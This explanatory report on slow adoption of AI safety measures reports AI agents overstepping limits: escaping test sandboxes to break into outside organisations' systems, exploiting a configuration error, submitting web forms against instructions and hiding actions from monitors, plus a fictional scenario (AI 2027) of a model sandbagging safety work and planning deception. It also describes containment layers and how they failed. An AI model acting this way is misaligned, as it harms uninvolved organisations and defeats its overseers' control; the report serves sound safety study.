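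The same method changes how the system treats human writing. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as a person might, including when the person is lying. A Scientist AI would try to explain why the text was written. If a manufacturer claims on its website that a drug is safe, possible explanations include that the drug is safe and that the manufacturer wants to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues also try to keep the system from acquiring goals by accident. Its training would not depend on how its answers affect the world. When a forecast might influence events, as with an election, users could ask about an imaginary world without the system, so that it could not make its own prediction come true. They claim the system would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more power would bring it closer to that solution. The argument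 is theoretical, and a real system would only ever approximate the solution.

Scientist AI has three proposed uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. To check an agent, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Although Scientist AI would be a new architecture, in this role it would be an add-on safeguard for ordinary agents, much like the critic in Chrome.

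In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. He planned to demonstrate the method on openly available models and then persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a larger version. Bengio said at the time that a system that checks an agent should be at least as capable as the agent, so size matters. By late 2026 no leading AI company had announced that it was using a Scientist AI, either as a product or to check its agents. How much performance a Scientist AI would lose compared with an agent remains unknown because no full-scale version exists.

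The most common objection is that customers want agents. Someone who needs a flight would rather have it booked than receive a forecast of its price. The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader version of this argument in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He thought agents would also become more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because agents can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make. A customer could also turn a question-answering system into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

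Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can provide good hypotheses and experiments, which are mainly what a scientist needs, without having goals. Customers who insist on agents could use a Scientist AI to check them. But that still adds the cost of an extra system, and developers could decide not to use one. Bengio and colleagues also say that some people may deliberately release dangerous agents for profit or other reasons.

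Scientist AI is still in the first stage of the adoption delay, between the idea and a working version. Demand probably affects how much money the idea attracts, but it does not yet explain why nobody uses a Scientist AI, because there is no working version to use. Higee, the compact distillation machine that Kletz described, got past this stage and still found few buyers, so a working Scientist AI might not be widely adopted either.

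### Values and hazardous knowledge in initial training

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In the first and much longer phase, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In the second, developers train it to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. Aydin and colleagues argued in June 2025 that values added so late are easy to remove, and proposed "model raising", in which training would include those values from the first token onward.

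Aydin and colleagues' main idea is to rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would read an account by someone reading the novel. A factual article on forestry might become a conversation with a grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and why it deserves care. The texts would also progress from simple definitions of honesty to difficult ethical problems in medicine or law. The researchers hope that learning knowledge and values together would make it harder for a model to use its knowledge against its values.

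Aydin and colleagues present no experiments, but they discuss the drawbacks. Somebody would have to rewrite the whole training collection, and they suggest using existing models. At $1 per million tokens, rewriting 10 trillion tokens would cost about $10 million, which a large AI company could afford. A more serious problem is that the new model would learn from text written by a model with imperfect values. They reply that current models behave well when nobody is trying to manipulate them. That deals with deliberate attacks, but not with mistakes the older model makes on its own.

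The commercial objection is that companies want a neutral model they can adapt to many products, and a model with strong values of its own might resist being adapted. The proposal's answer is that a product isn't worth much if a clever user can turn it against its owner. The proposal also requires agreement on which values to teach, and values taught at that stage will be difficult to change later.

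Some experimental evidence supports less ambitious versions. *Alignment Pretraining*, discussed earlier in connection with the alignment tax, tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the training data included artificial text, such as stories, in which AI systems behave well, the models chose the worse option in 9 percent of test situations, down from 45 percent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The models were small by the standards of leading developers, and choosing an answer in a test is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

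Other researchers have removed text from the training data instead of adding it. In August 2025 a group that included EleutherAI, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute reported on models of the same size that it had trained from scratch without text on hazardous biology. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and the group found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, over up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, much better than models given safeguards after pre-training. But a filtered model could still use such information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's accuracy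 above random guessing by a third on questions about those weapons, with little effect on its other abilities.

OpenAI was already using such filters in released models. It said in August 2025 that it had removed some of this material from the training data of gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, and that it had reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Filtering makes particular sense for downloadable models, because users can retrain them to remove refusals and the developer cannot recall them. It is also easy to adopt, since developers already filter training text for quality. This may be an example of the quiet adoption Kletz found in chemical plants, since OpenAI made the change before the most detailed public evidence appeared and without a disaster to prompt it.

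Filtering is much easier to adopt than model raising because a developer can remove a narrow category of text and leave everything else alone. But it protects against far fewer dangers, since a model trained without text about pathogens can still deceive its users or misuse a computer. Filtering out knowledge that helps somebody make a weapon can also remove knowledge that would help a doctor or vaccine researcher.

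Both changes have to wait for a new model, because a developer cannot remove a text from a model's pre-training afterwards. Cars already on the road pose a similar problem, but a milder one for AI because companies replace their models far more often than people replace cars. It is harder to find out whether a large change works. A company can try a new filter for outgoing messages on an existing agent in an afternoon, but to test model raising properly it would have to pre-train a large model on rewritten text and compare it with one trained in the usual way. Small experiments reduce the risk, but some of the behaviour that worries researchers most appears only in very capable models.

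### The main causes of delay

CaMeL is the only proposal for which lost performance is the best-supported cause of delay, and several groups have measured that loss. The evidence suggests that the other proposals face obstacles at an earlier stage, such as the lack of a working version or an agreed standard.

| Proposal | First proposed | Measured cost | Adoption by late 2026 | Main cause of delay |
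|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating decisions from untrusted text | April 2023; CaMeL in March 2025 | 77% of AgentDojo tasks solved, against 84% undefended; 0% against 53% on tasks that need replanning | Experimental option in Microsoft's Agent Framework; Chrome uses a related add-on safeguard | Agents become less useful on open-ended tasks |
| Keeping reasoning readable | Joint appeal in July 2025 | No agreed estimate | Already common, but OpenAI reported a decline in GPT-6 Astra | No agreed minimum that developers have to preserve |
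| Scientist AI | February 2025 | Unknown | Research at LawZero; no announced use by a leading company | No full-scale working version |
| Values and hazardous knowledge in initial training | Model raising in June 2025; OpenAI's filters are older | Little loss from filtering in small models; unknown for model raising | OpenAI has filtered some hazardous text; model raising remains a proposal | For filtering, its narrow scope; for model raising, the need to train a large new model to test it |

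## Isolating AI agents during training and testing

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted one safety measure much faster than any of these four proposals. They cut their most capable models off from the live internet during much of their training and testing. Both companies made the change within about three months, after learning that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

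### Isolation before July 2026

The idea of isolating AI agents dates back to at least 2016, when James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy discussed in "The AGI Containment Problem" how to build a sealed environment for testing an AI that might interfere with its tests or copy itself to the internet. By the 2020s, AI developers routinely used sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside.

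Anthropic began testing its models' hacking abilities in February 2025. In a typical test, the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that most of these tests use environments with no internet connection. But the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That layer was the configuration of the environment, so if somebody set the environment up wrongly, little else kept the model off the internet.

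OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in some hacking tests, so that they could find their own tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. OpenAI also let models use tools with internet access in some of its research.

Warning signs had appeared by early July. OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after agents in a hacking test had caused an outage in an internal service. According to OpenAI, its security team repaired the service and the tests resumed. The attack on the AI company Hugging Face began six days later. The team had fixed the faults it knew about but had not stopped the tests long enough to find the others.

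### The incidents and the pauses

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It had already paused the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it then decided case by case which to resume.

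Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. It had begun to isolate riskier work from the internet, with controls designed to contain a model even if one component was compromised.

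OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been offline. The incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

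The review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had wrongly been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In September it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It still believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation does not correct the models' behaviour. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent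 of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that hacking tests would run without internet access by default. The only outside connection would be to the model itself, and testers would have to check this before every evaluation. Anthropic asked outside organisations to follow the same rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It allowed exceptions where a test needs the internet. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape.

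By September, OpenAI had gone further and removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. But on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in copies of its systems. It resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause, and published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

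OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), shows that the offline environment already existed before the September incident and that the model had found a way out of it. The September pause was therefore meant to repair the new design. Some press reports incorrectly describe the environment as a response to the incident.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting forms against their instructions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic considered the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according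 to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. In tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but that is weak evidence of how they will handle new ones.

### How an offline environment works

When an agent with live internet access opens a page or submits a form, its request goes to a real website. In an offline environment, the request goes to a stored copy, so a mistaken or malicious action affects nobody outside. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that OpenAI's agents still have browsers, coding tools and applications to practise with, but the web pages come from a saved and indexed collection. Agents can communicate only with other agents they have permission to contact.

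The separation is not complete. Diario TI reports that OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. It therefore protects the environment with several layers, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes:

- a sandbox limits what the model is allowed to do;
- a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, separates the model's work from the physical computer;
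- network barriers cut the whole group of computers off from the internet.

Three layers of isolation can provide much less protection than they seem to, because one mistake can weaken several layers at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each layer. If the chances are independent, it would get through all three about once in a million attempts. But if getting through the first layer raised its chance of passing each of the others to 1 in 2, it would get out about once in 400 attempts.

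OpenAI changed the architecture of the system around the models but left their internal design the same. It removed a connection that training tasks had depended on and replaced it with a stored copy. This was also a retrofit, because the company applied the change to research systems already in use.

Replacing the live web with a copy resembles Kletz's advice to keep less of a dangerous material on site. But the barriers around the copy are add-on safeguards that a wrong setting can defeat, as happened in September. The offline environment therefore does not meet the AIChE's standard for inherent protection. Its protection also ends when a model is released, because customers want agents that can use the real internet.

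### Costs in realism and speed

A stored copy of the web lacks pages that nobody saved, and it cannot fully reproduce sites that change when a visitor logs in or buys something. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. But the article *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, says it is unclear how effective the approach will be in practice.

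An offline copy with many missing pages could also make models harder to contain, because it would give them more reasons to look outside. According to Diario TI, the model in the September incident was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and the search tool it was supposed to use had returned nothing useful. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that every hacking task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it.

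A more speculative concern is that models trained on a replica might learn to treat everything they see as unreal. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. It had received false information about its environment, so the case does not show that offline training causes such beliefs. But developers could test for the effect before releasing agents to work on real websites.

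The change also slowed research. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. In November it said that its safety requirements as a whole were slowing the release of new models.

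Complete physical separation would cost more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in October that research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports that he doubted the security gain would justify this for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's version avoids much of this expense by keeping some outside connections, but those connections make it less secure than the separation Adler described.

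An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whom UNN also cites, gave a more practical reason why developers had not disconnected their models. Training runs need many tools, and thousands of researchers constantly create and modify the environments, so a barrier that is secure on Monday may have a new gap by Friday. According to the Lowyat.NET article, the engineer still considered the problem solvable.

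### Audits and engineering

Audits and outside evaluators are a common response to incidents like these. One criticism is that they leave the engineering unchanged, because only the developer can rebuild a weak barrier that an evaluator reports. A company might also add reviews and committees because they cost less than changing its research systems. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, Rosenquist (2026) suspects that the AI companies, though technically brilliant, lack the cybersecurity experience and leadership to manage such risks. If he is right, engineering changes will keep failing until the companies also change who makes the decisions.

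In this case the companies did change the engineering, and outside review helped them find problems. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while preparing material for METR. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

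METR and Redwood had carried out this pilot review earlier in 2026, so their findings do not directly show how secure the new offline environment is. Most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. During its own tests, the attacking agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice. In the September incident, the model used a route of the second kind and still had hours of access before somebody stopped it.

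OpenAI has since made such tests part of its safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case is somewhat like the certificate a US submarine needs before it can dive without restrictions, but a submarine programme manager has to convince an independent office within the Navy. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decision to go ahead, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. An outside evaluator with the power to delay a training run would be closer to the Navy's arrangement.

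### Why the companies moved quickly

Measured from OpenAI's disclosure, the main steps took less than three months:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports that it has begun isolating riskier research from the internet | 18 August | 28 |
| Anthropic announces that hacking tests will be offline by default | 31 August | 41 |
| OpenAI's frontier training is already offline when a model gets out | 20 September | 61 |
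| OpenAI resumes frontier training | 1 October | 72 |
| Anthropic reports that it has cut live web access for internal evaluations | 9 October | 80 |

Parliament took 79 days after the Armagh collision just to pass a law on train brakes. But counting from the 2016 paper on containment, isolation took about ten years to be adopted, and nearly all of that time passed before the first public incident.

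Each company owned most of the system it had to change. OpenAI could disconnect its training computers without waiting for Anthropic, whereas a railroad that fitted air brakes still had to run its trains with other companies' cars. Each company's managers could also stop the work and pay for the changes, so the same people held all three powers. The main exception was testing by outside partners. One partner had built the environments where all four of Anthropic's incidents happened, and Anthropic had to ask its partners to adopt its new rules.

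The solution was also familiar. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests were already supposed to run offline, and engineers in other fields had used sandboxes and network barriers for decades. The companies did not have to invent a new kind of model or retrain an old one. OpenAI had to build a large stored copy of the web, but it could do so in weeks because the work was mostly collecting pages and making them searchable.

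The harm was public, and it affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI eventually informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The incidents opened something like a policy window inside the companies, and delays that had seemed too expensive in June became acceptable in August. It is hard to say how much of this was due to publicity, because OpenAI had other reasons to act, including early evidence in August that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

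Even a finished fix can take months to reach users. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and many other programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

The new restrictions may have been easier to adopt because they are provisional. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and was still doing so on 18 November. According to Engadget, it has not explained what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's condition for restoring access is similarly general. Neither company has published a test that its safeguards must pass before it reconnects its models, so each can decide for itself when the safeguards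 are good enough.

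## Whether AI developers could be moved to a safer but less competitive design

Cutting training off from the internet left the models unchanged. Some researchers want developers to go much further and replace today's kind of AI with a different kind that is safer by design. The replacement would probably be less capable or more expensive at first, so a company that adopted it could lose business to competitors. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a design is worth pursuing anyway.

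### The dispute over steering AI

In April 2025 Abram Demski, who studies the theory of AI agents, posted a list of priorities on an online forum. His top priority was to develop a safer technology that the leading AI companies could switch to. He wrote that this could be a modified version of today's language models, a system built on an existing mathematical theory of agents, or something entirely new. He suggested that researchers take published demonstrations of unsafe AI behaviour and build a system that does better on several of them without being tuned to do so. He also wanted AI to act less like an independent agent, for example by helping people put their own thoughts into words instead of writing for them.

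Demski's main argument is that a safer alternative makes it cheaper for a company to take warning signs seriously. Suppose a company sees a sign that its AI is dangerous, and continuing will cost it 200 if the sign is right. If its only other option is to stop, at a cost of 100, stopping is worthwhile only if the company thinks the sign is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If it can switch to a safe design at a cost of 30, switching is worthwhile above 15 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how an alternative could matter even if no company would choose it in normal times.

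Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that it seemed very hard to make such a design competitive enough. Although he did not expect the most powerful future systems to be simple extensions of today's, he doubted whether anybody could deliberately steer AI towards something quite different and safer. He thought other approaches were more likely to work.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, agreed and asked for a historical example of people deliberately moving to a safer but significantly less competitive technology. Several participants thought the answer was obvious. One said that governments constantly impose safety rules that make products more expensive. Another listed asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, all of which societies largely gave up once they knew these were harmful.

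Gietelink Oldenziel then explained that he had meant only cases where a society deliberately develops a technology based on a different principle, slightly less competitive than the harmful one, in order to replace it. He thinks that people propose this because it sounds appealing, and that they overestimate their influence over technology. In his view, it is usually better to reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or regulate or ban the harmful technology. He contrasts deliberate steering with the switch from ivory to plastic billiard balls, which helped elephants but succeeded mainly because plastic was cheaper.

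One participant thought that AI developers could find designs that are both safe and competitive if they had time to try many, as happened with explosives. Early chemists had few explosives to choose from, so armies sometimes accepted unstable ones that killed their own soldiers. As chemistry advanced, people found explosives that were both stable and powerful. But the participant warned that a first serious mistake with very capable AI might leave no chance to try again.

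It is also unclear which design developers should adopt. Researchers have many theories of how neural networks learn and what would make them safe, and none is clearly better than the others. To switch, a company would have to abandon systems it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on because of a theory that many of its own researchers might not accept. A few proposed designs, such as Scientist AI, are fairly specific, but nobody has shown that they work at full scale.

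### Solar power

Gietelink Oldenziel considered solar power the best possible counterexample to his own view, but doubted that it had replaced much fossil fuel or that public policy deserved the credit. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that people long dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury, until research, policy support and larger-scale production made it cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions.

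Solar power has become much cheaper. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, puts the price of solar panels at about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates that electricity from large new solar plants cost 41.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, a drop of about 90 percent. Solar power was no longer the less competitive technology in many places, although these figures leave out most of the cost of supplying electricity when the sun isn't shining.

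Solar cells were first developed for reasons other than protecting the environment. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical cell in 1954, and satellites were an important early use because they needed a light power source and their owners could pay a very high price. After the oil crisis of 1973, governments funded solar research to reduce their dependence on oil. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Chinese manufacturers then built large factories to supply the market that Germany and other countries had created.

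In a 2018 paper, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT estimated how much factors such as the amount of silicon and the size of the factory contributed to a fall of about 97 percent in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60 percent of the fall to policies that helped the market grow. They also found that public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period. The two findings overlap, because a growing market gives companies a reason to pay for research.

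Nobody can observe a world without the subsidies, so the 60 percent depends on how much of the market's growth one credits to policy. The economist Todd Gerarden instead used a model of competition among panel makers to estimate what would have happened without subsidies to buyers. He found that the subsidies raised solar installation worldwide by 49 percent between 2010 and 2015, not counting the effect of the innovation they encouraged. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the panels (1 ÷ 1.49) would have been installed anyway. But panels were already fairly cheap by 2010, partly because of earlier subsidies. The evidence suggests that policy had more than a small effect, though neither study shows that solar power would have failed without it.

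Much of the online argument about how far solar power has spread came from confusing electricity with energy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that renewables had reached about 40 percent of energy production in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel correctly objected that this was a share of electricity and covered only Europe, whereas he had been talking about the world's total energy use, which includes fuel for cars, heating and industry.

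| Solar power's share worldwide | Share |
|---|---|
| Electricity, 2024 | 6.9% |
| Electricity, first half of 2025 | 8.8% |
| Total energy, 2024, counting only the electricity produced | about 1.3% |
| Total energy, 2024, counting the fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity | about 3% |

The electricity figures come from Ember, an energy research organisation. The lower figure for total energy compares about 2,130 terawatt-hours of solar electricity with the Energy Institute's total of 592 exajoules. The higher one allows for the heat that fossil-fuel power stations waste. Gietelink Oldenziel was right that solar power still supplied a small part of the world's energy. He was less convincing about wind, which he expected never to compete without large subsidies. IRENA found that new onshore wind farms produced electricity even more cheaply than solar plants in 2024, though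 its cost figures again leave out most of the cost of backup.

Solar power shows that governments can help make an uncompetitive technology competitive, but the method may not transfer well to AI. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a 90 percent fall takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in the total number made (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Somebody had to buy the expensive early panels, and the process took decades. Coal power did not become much cheaper in the meantime, whereas a new kind of AI would have to catch up with language models that are improving every year.

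Demski argued that researchers know roughly what an AI experiment of a given size costs, so the problem is to raise the money, and that a strong enough safety case might persuade people to provide it. But researchers can know the cost of a training run without knowing how many runs a new design will need before it works.

### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Around 1930, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began to replace more dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

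CFCs were replaced first in the uses where that was easiest. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers could use other gases or pumps instead. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer, knew of possible substitutes but expected them to cost several times as much. It cut back its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. Without a rule, customers had little reason to pay more for a refrigerant whose benefits would be spread across the whole world.

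In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the Antarctic loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of the main substitutes, HFC-134a, entered commercial production around 1990, and governments tightened the treaty as substitutes became available. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

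A ban on CFCs was easier to achieve because it suited the large producers. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the large chemical companies were well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, which customers would have little choice but to buy once the cheaper product was banned. Historians disagree about whether DuPont acted mainly on the science or in its own interest, but it had little to lose from an international rule that applied to its competitors too.

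The treaty also restricted its members' trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so those countries could not easily take over the market. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their cost. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls.

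The economics were unusually favourable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that the US government estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. In the adopter's calculation, *p* × *s* × *B* was far greater than *C* even for a country acting alone. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a safer kind of AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

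The case partly supports both sides. The rule was a large part of why substitutes were developed, as Gietelink Oldenziel would expect, since DuPont had left its substitutes undeveloped for years without one. But governments could agree to the rule more easily because they had good reason to think substitutes were possible, which supports Demski. The substitutes only had to be plausible before the treaty. Some of the replacements still damaged ozone, though less, and HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well.

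### Does safety research slow only the careful companies?

A replacement design is optional if no rule requires it, and so is any other product of safety research. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that optional research could make matters worse. ("P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) The argument has four premises:

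1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Higher safety standards slow a company down.
3. Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless ones do.

If all four are true, each new safety method slows the cautious companies and helps the reckless ones take the lead. Investors then give more money to the leaders, who also use their better models to speed up their research. According to the essay, the cautious companies would stay close enough to regain the lead through luck or a breakthrough if there were less safety research. The essay therefore recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, if necessary by taking money from research.

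The essay itself calls the claim that safety slows development perhaps its weakest premise. A company that works 10 percent more slowly falls about five weeks behind in a year. If research makes the same safety tests quicker, so that they slow the company by only 2 percent, it falls about one week behind. A reckless company also has less reason to refuse a method that slows it so little. The essay accepts that this could happen, but adds that investors might still see safety spending as wasteful and avoid cautious companies.

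Whether developers adopt a safety measure has depended to some extent on how much money or usefulness they give up. OpenAI filtered its training data, which was cheap, and the leading companies adopted training on human feedback, which made models more useful. CaMeL, which can make agents much less useful, has hardly spread. The incidents of 2026 also count against the second premise, since OpenAI had to pause training for weeks because of weak containment. But failures can push developers towards safer designs only when they are visible, and the essay warns that a very advanced AI might hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

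In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) doubted that the whole industry would adopt a complete solution to the alignment problem, even if it added only 10 percent to the computing needed to train a model. Companies might promise to use it once their models became dangerous, and then misjudge when that was. In a comment on the essay, the researcher John Wentworth argued that a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would probably also be ahead in building capable AI, because the two problems are closely related. Ruthenis answered that alignment research could improve capabilities, but that other research might improve them faster without making anything safer.

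The total cost can also stay small if a company applies an expensive method only where it matters. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of a treatment that makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1 percent of actions, which raises the total cost by about 10 percent (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.10). Such a treatment could include sending the riskiest decisions to a slower model that is easier to understand, so a company could use a less competitive design without replacing its main one. This works only if the company can recognise the dangerous actions in advance. If it has to treat 1 percent of actions to be sure of catching them, the total cost nearly doubles.

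Research that makes AI systems safer can also increase the risk to the public. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that companies are likely to accept more risk than is good for society, because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a company will release an AI if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, while society would accept only 0.1 percent. The company keeps a system with a 10 percent risk in the laboratory. If research cuts the risk to 4 percent, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 4 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided. This assumes that the company would have held the riskier system back. If competition would have led it to release the system anyway, the same research reduces the public's risk from 10 percent to 4 percent.

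### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how a company might change its design after a warning. It makes the conditions necessary for such a change unusually clear, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence that the change would happen.

In the story, OpenBrain, a leading American company, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its models stop reasoning in readable text. In September researchers notice that Agent-4, the newest model, does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests that it has been doing that work badly on purpose. Using tools that examine its internal activity, they also find that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is worrying but not conclusive. In October an employee leaks it to the press,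 and the government gains a say in the company's decisions through a joint committee of officials and company leaders.

The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, mainly because a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee decides to slow down. The company isolates copies of Agent-4, catches the model in its deception and shuts it down. With help from outside researchers, it builds a series of new models called "Safer", beginning with one that reasons in English again. The US president uses emergency powers to transfer much of the other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The United States keeps its lead and later makes a deal with China.

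This outcome depends on researchers detecting the problem while they can still shut the model down, and on somebody making it public. It also requires a small committee with the power to stop the work and a government that can keep other American companies from taking advantage of the pause. The change takes months instead of decades because the company can return to readable reasoning, a design it had used before. The co-authors say that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem and that they do not endorse many of the actions in it, including concentrating enormous power in a few people.

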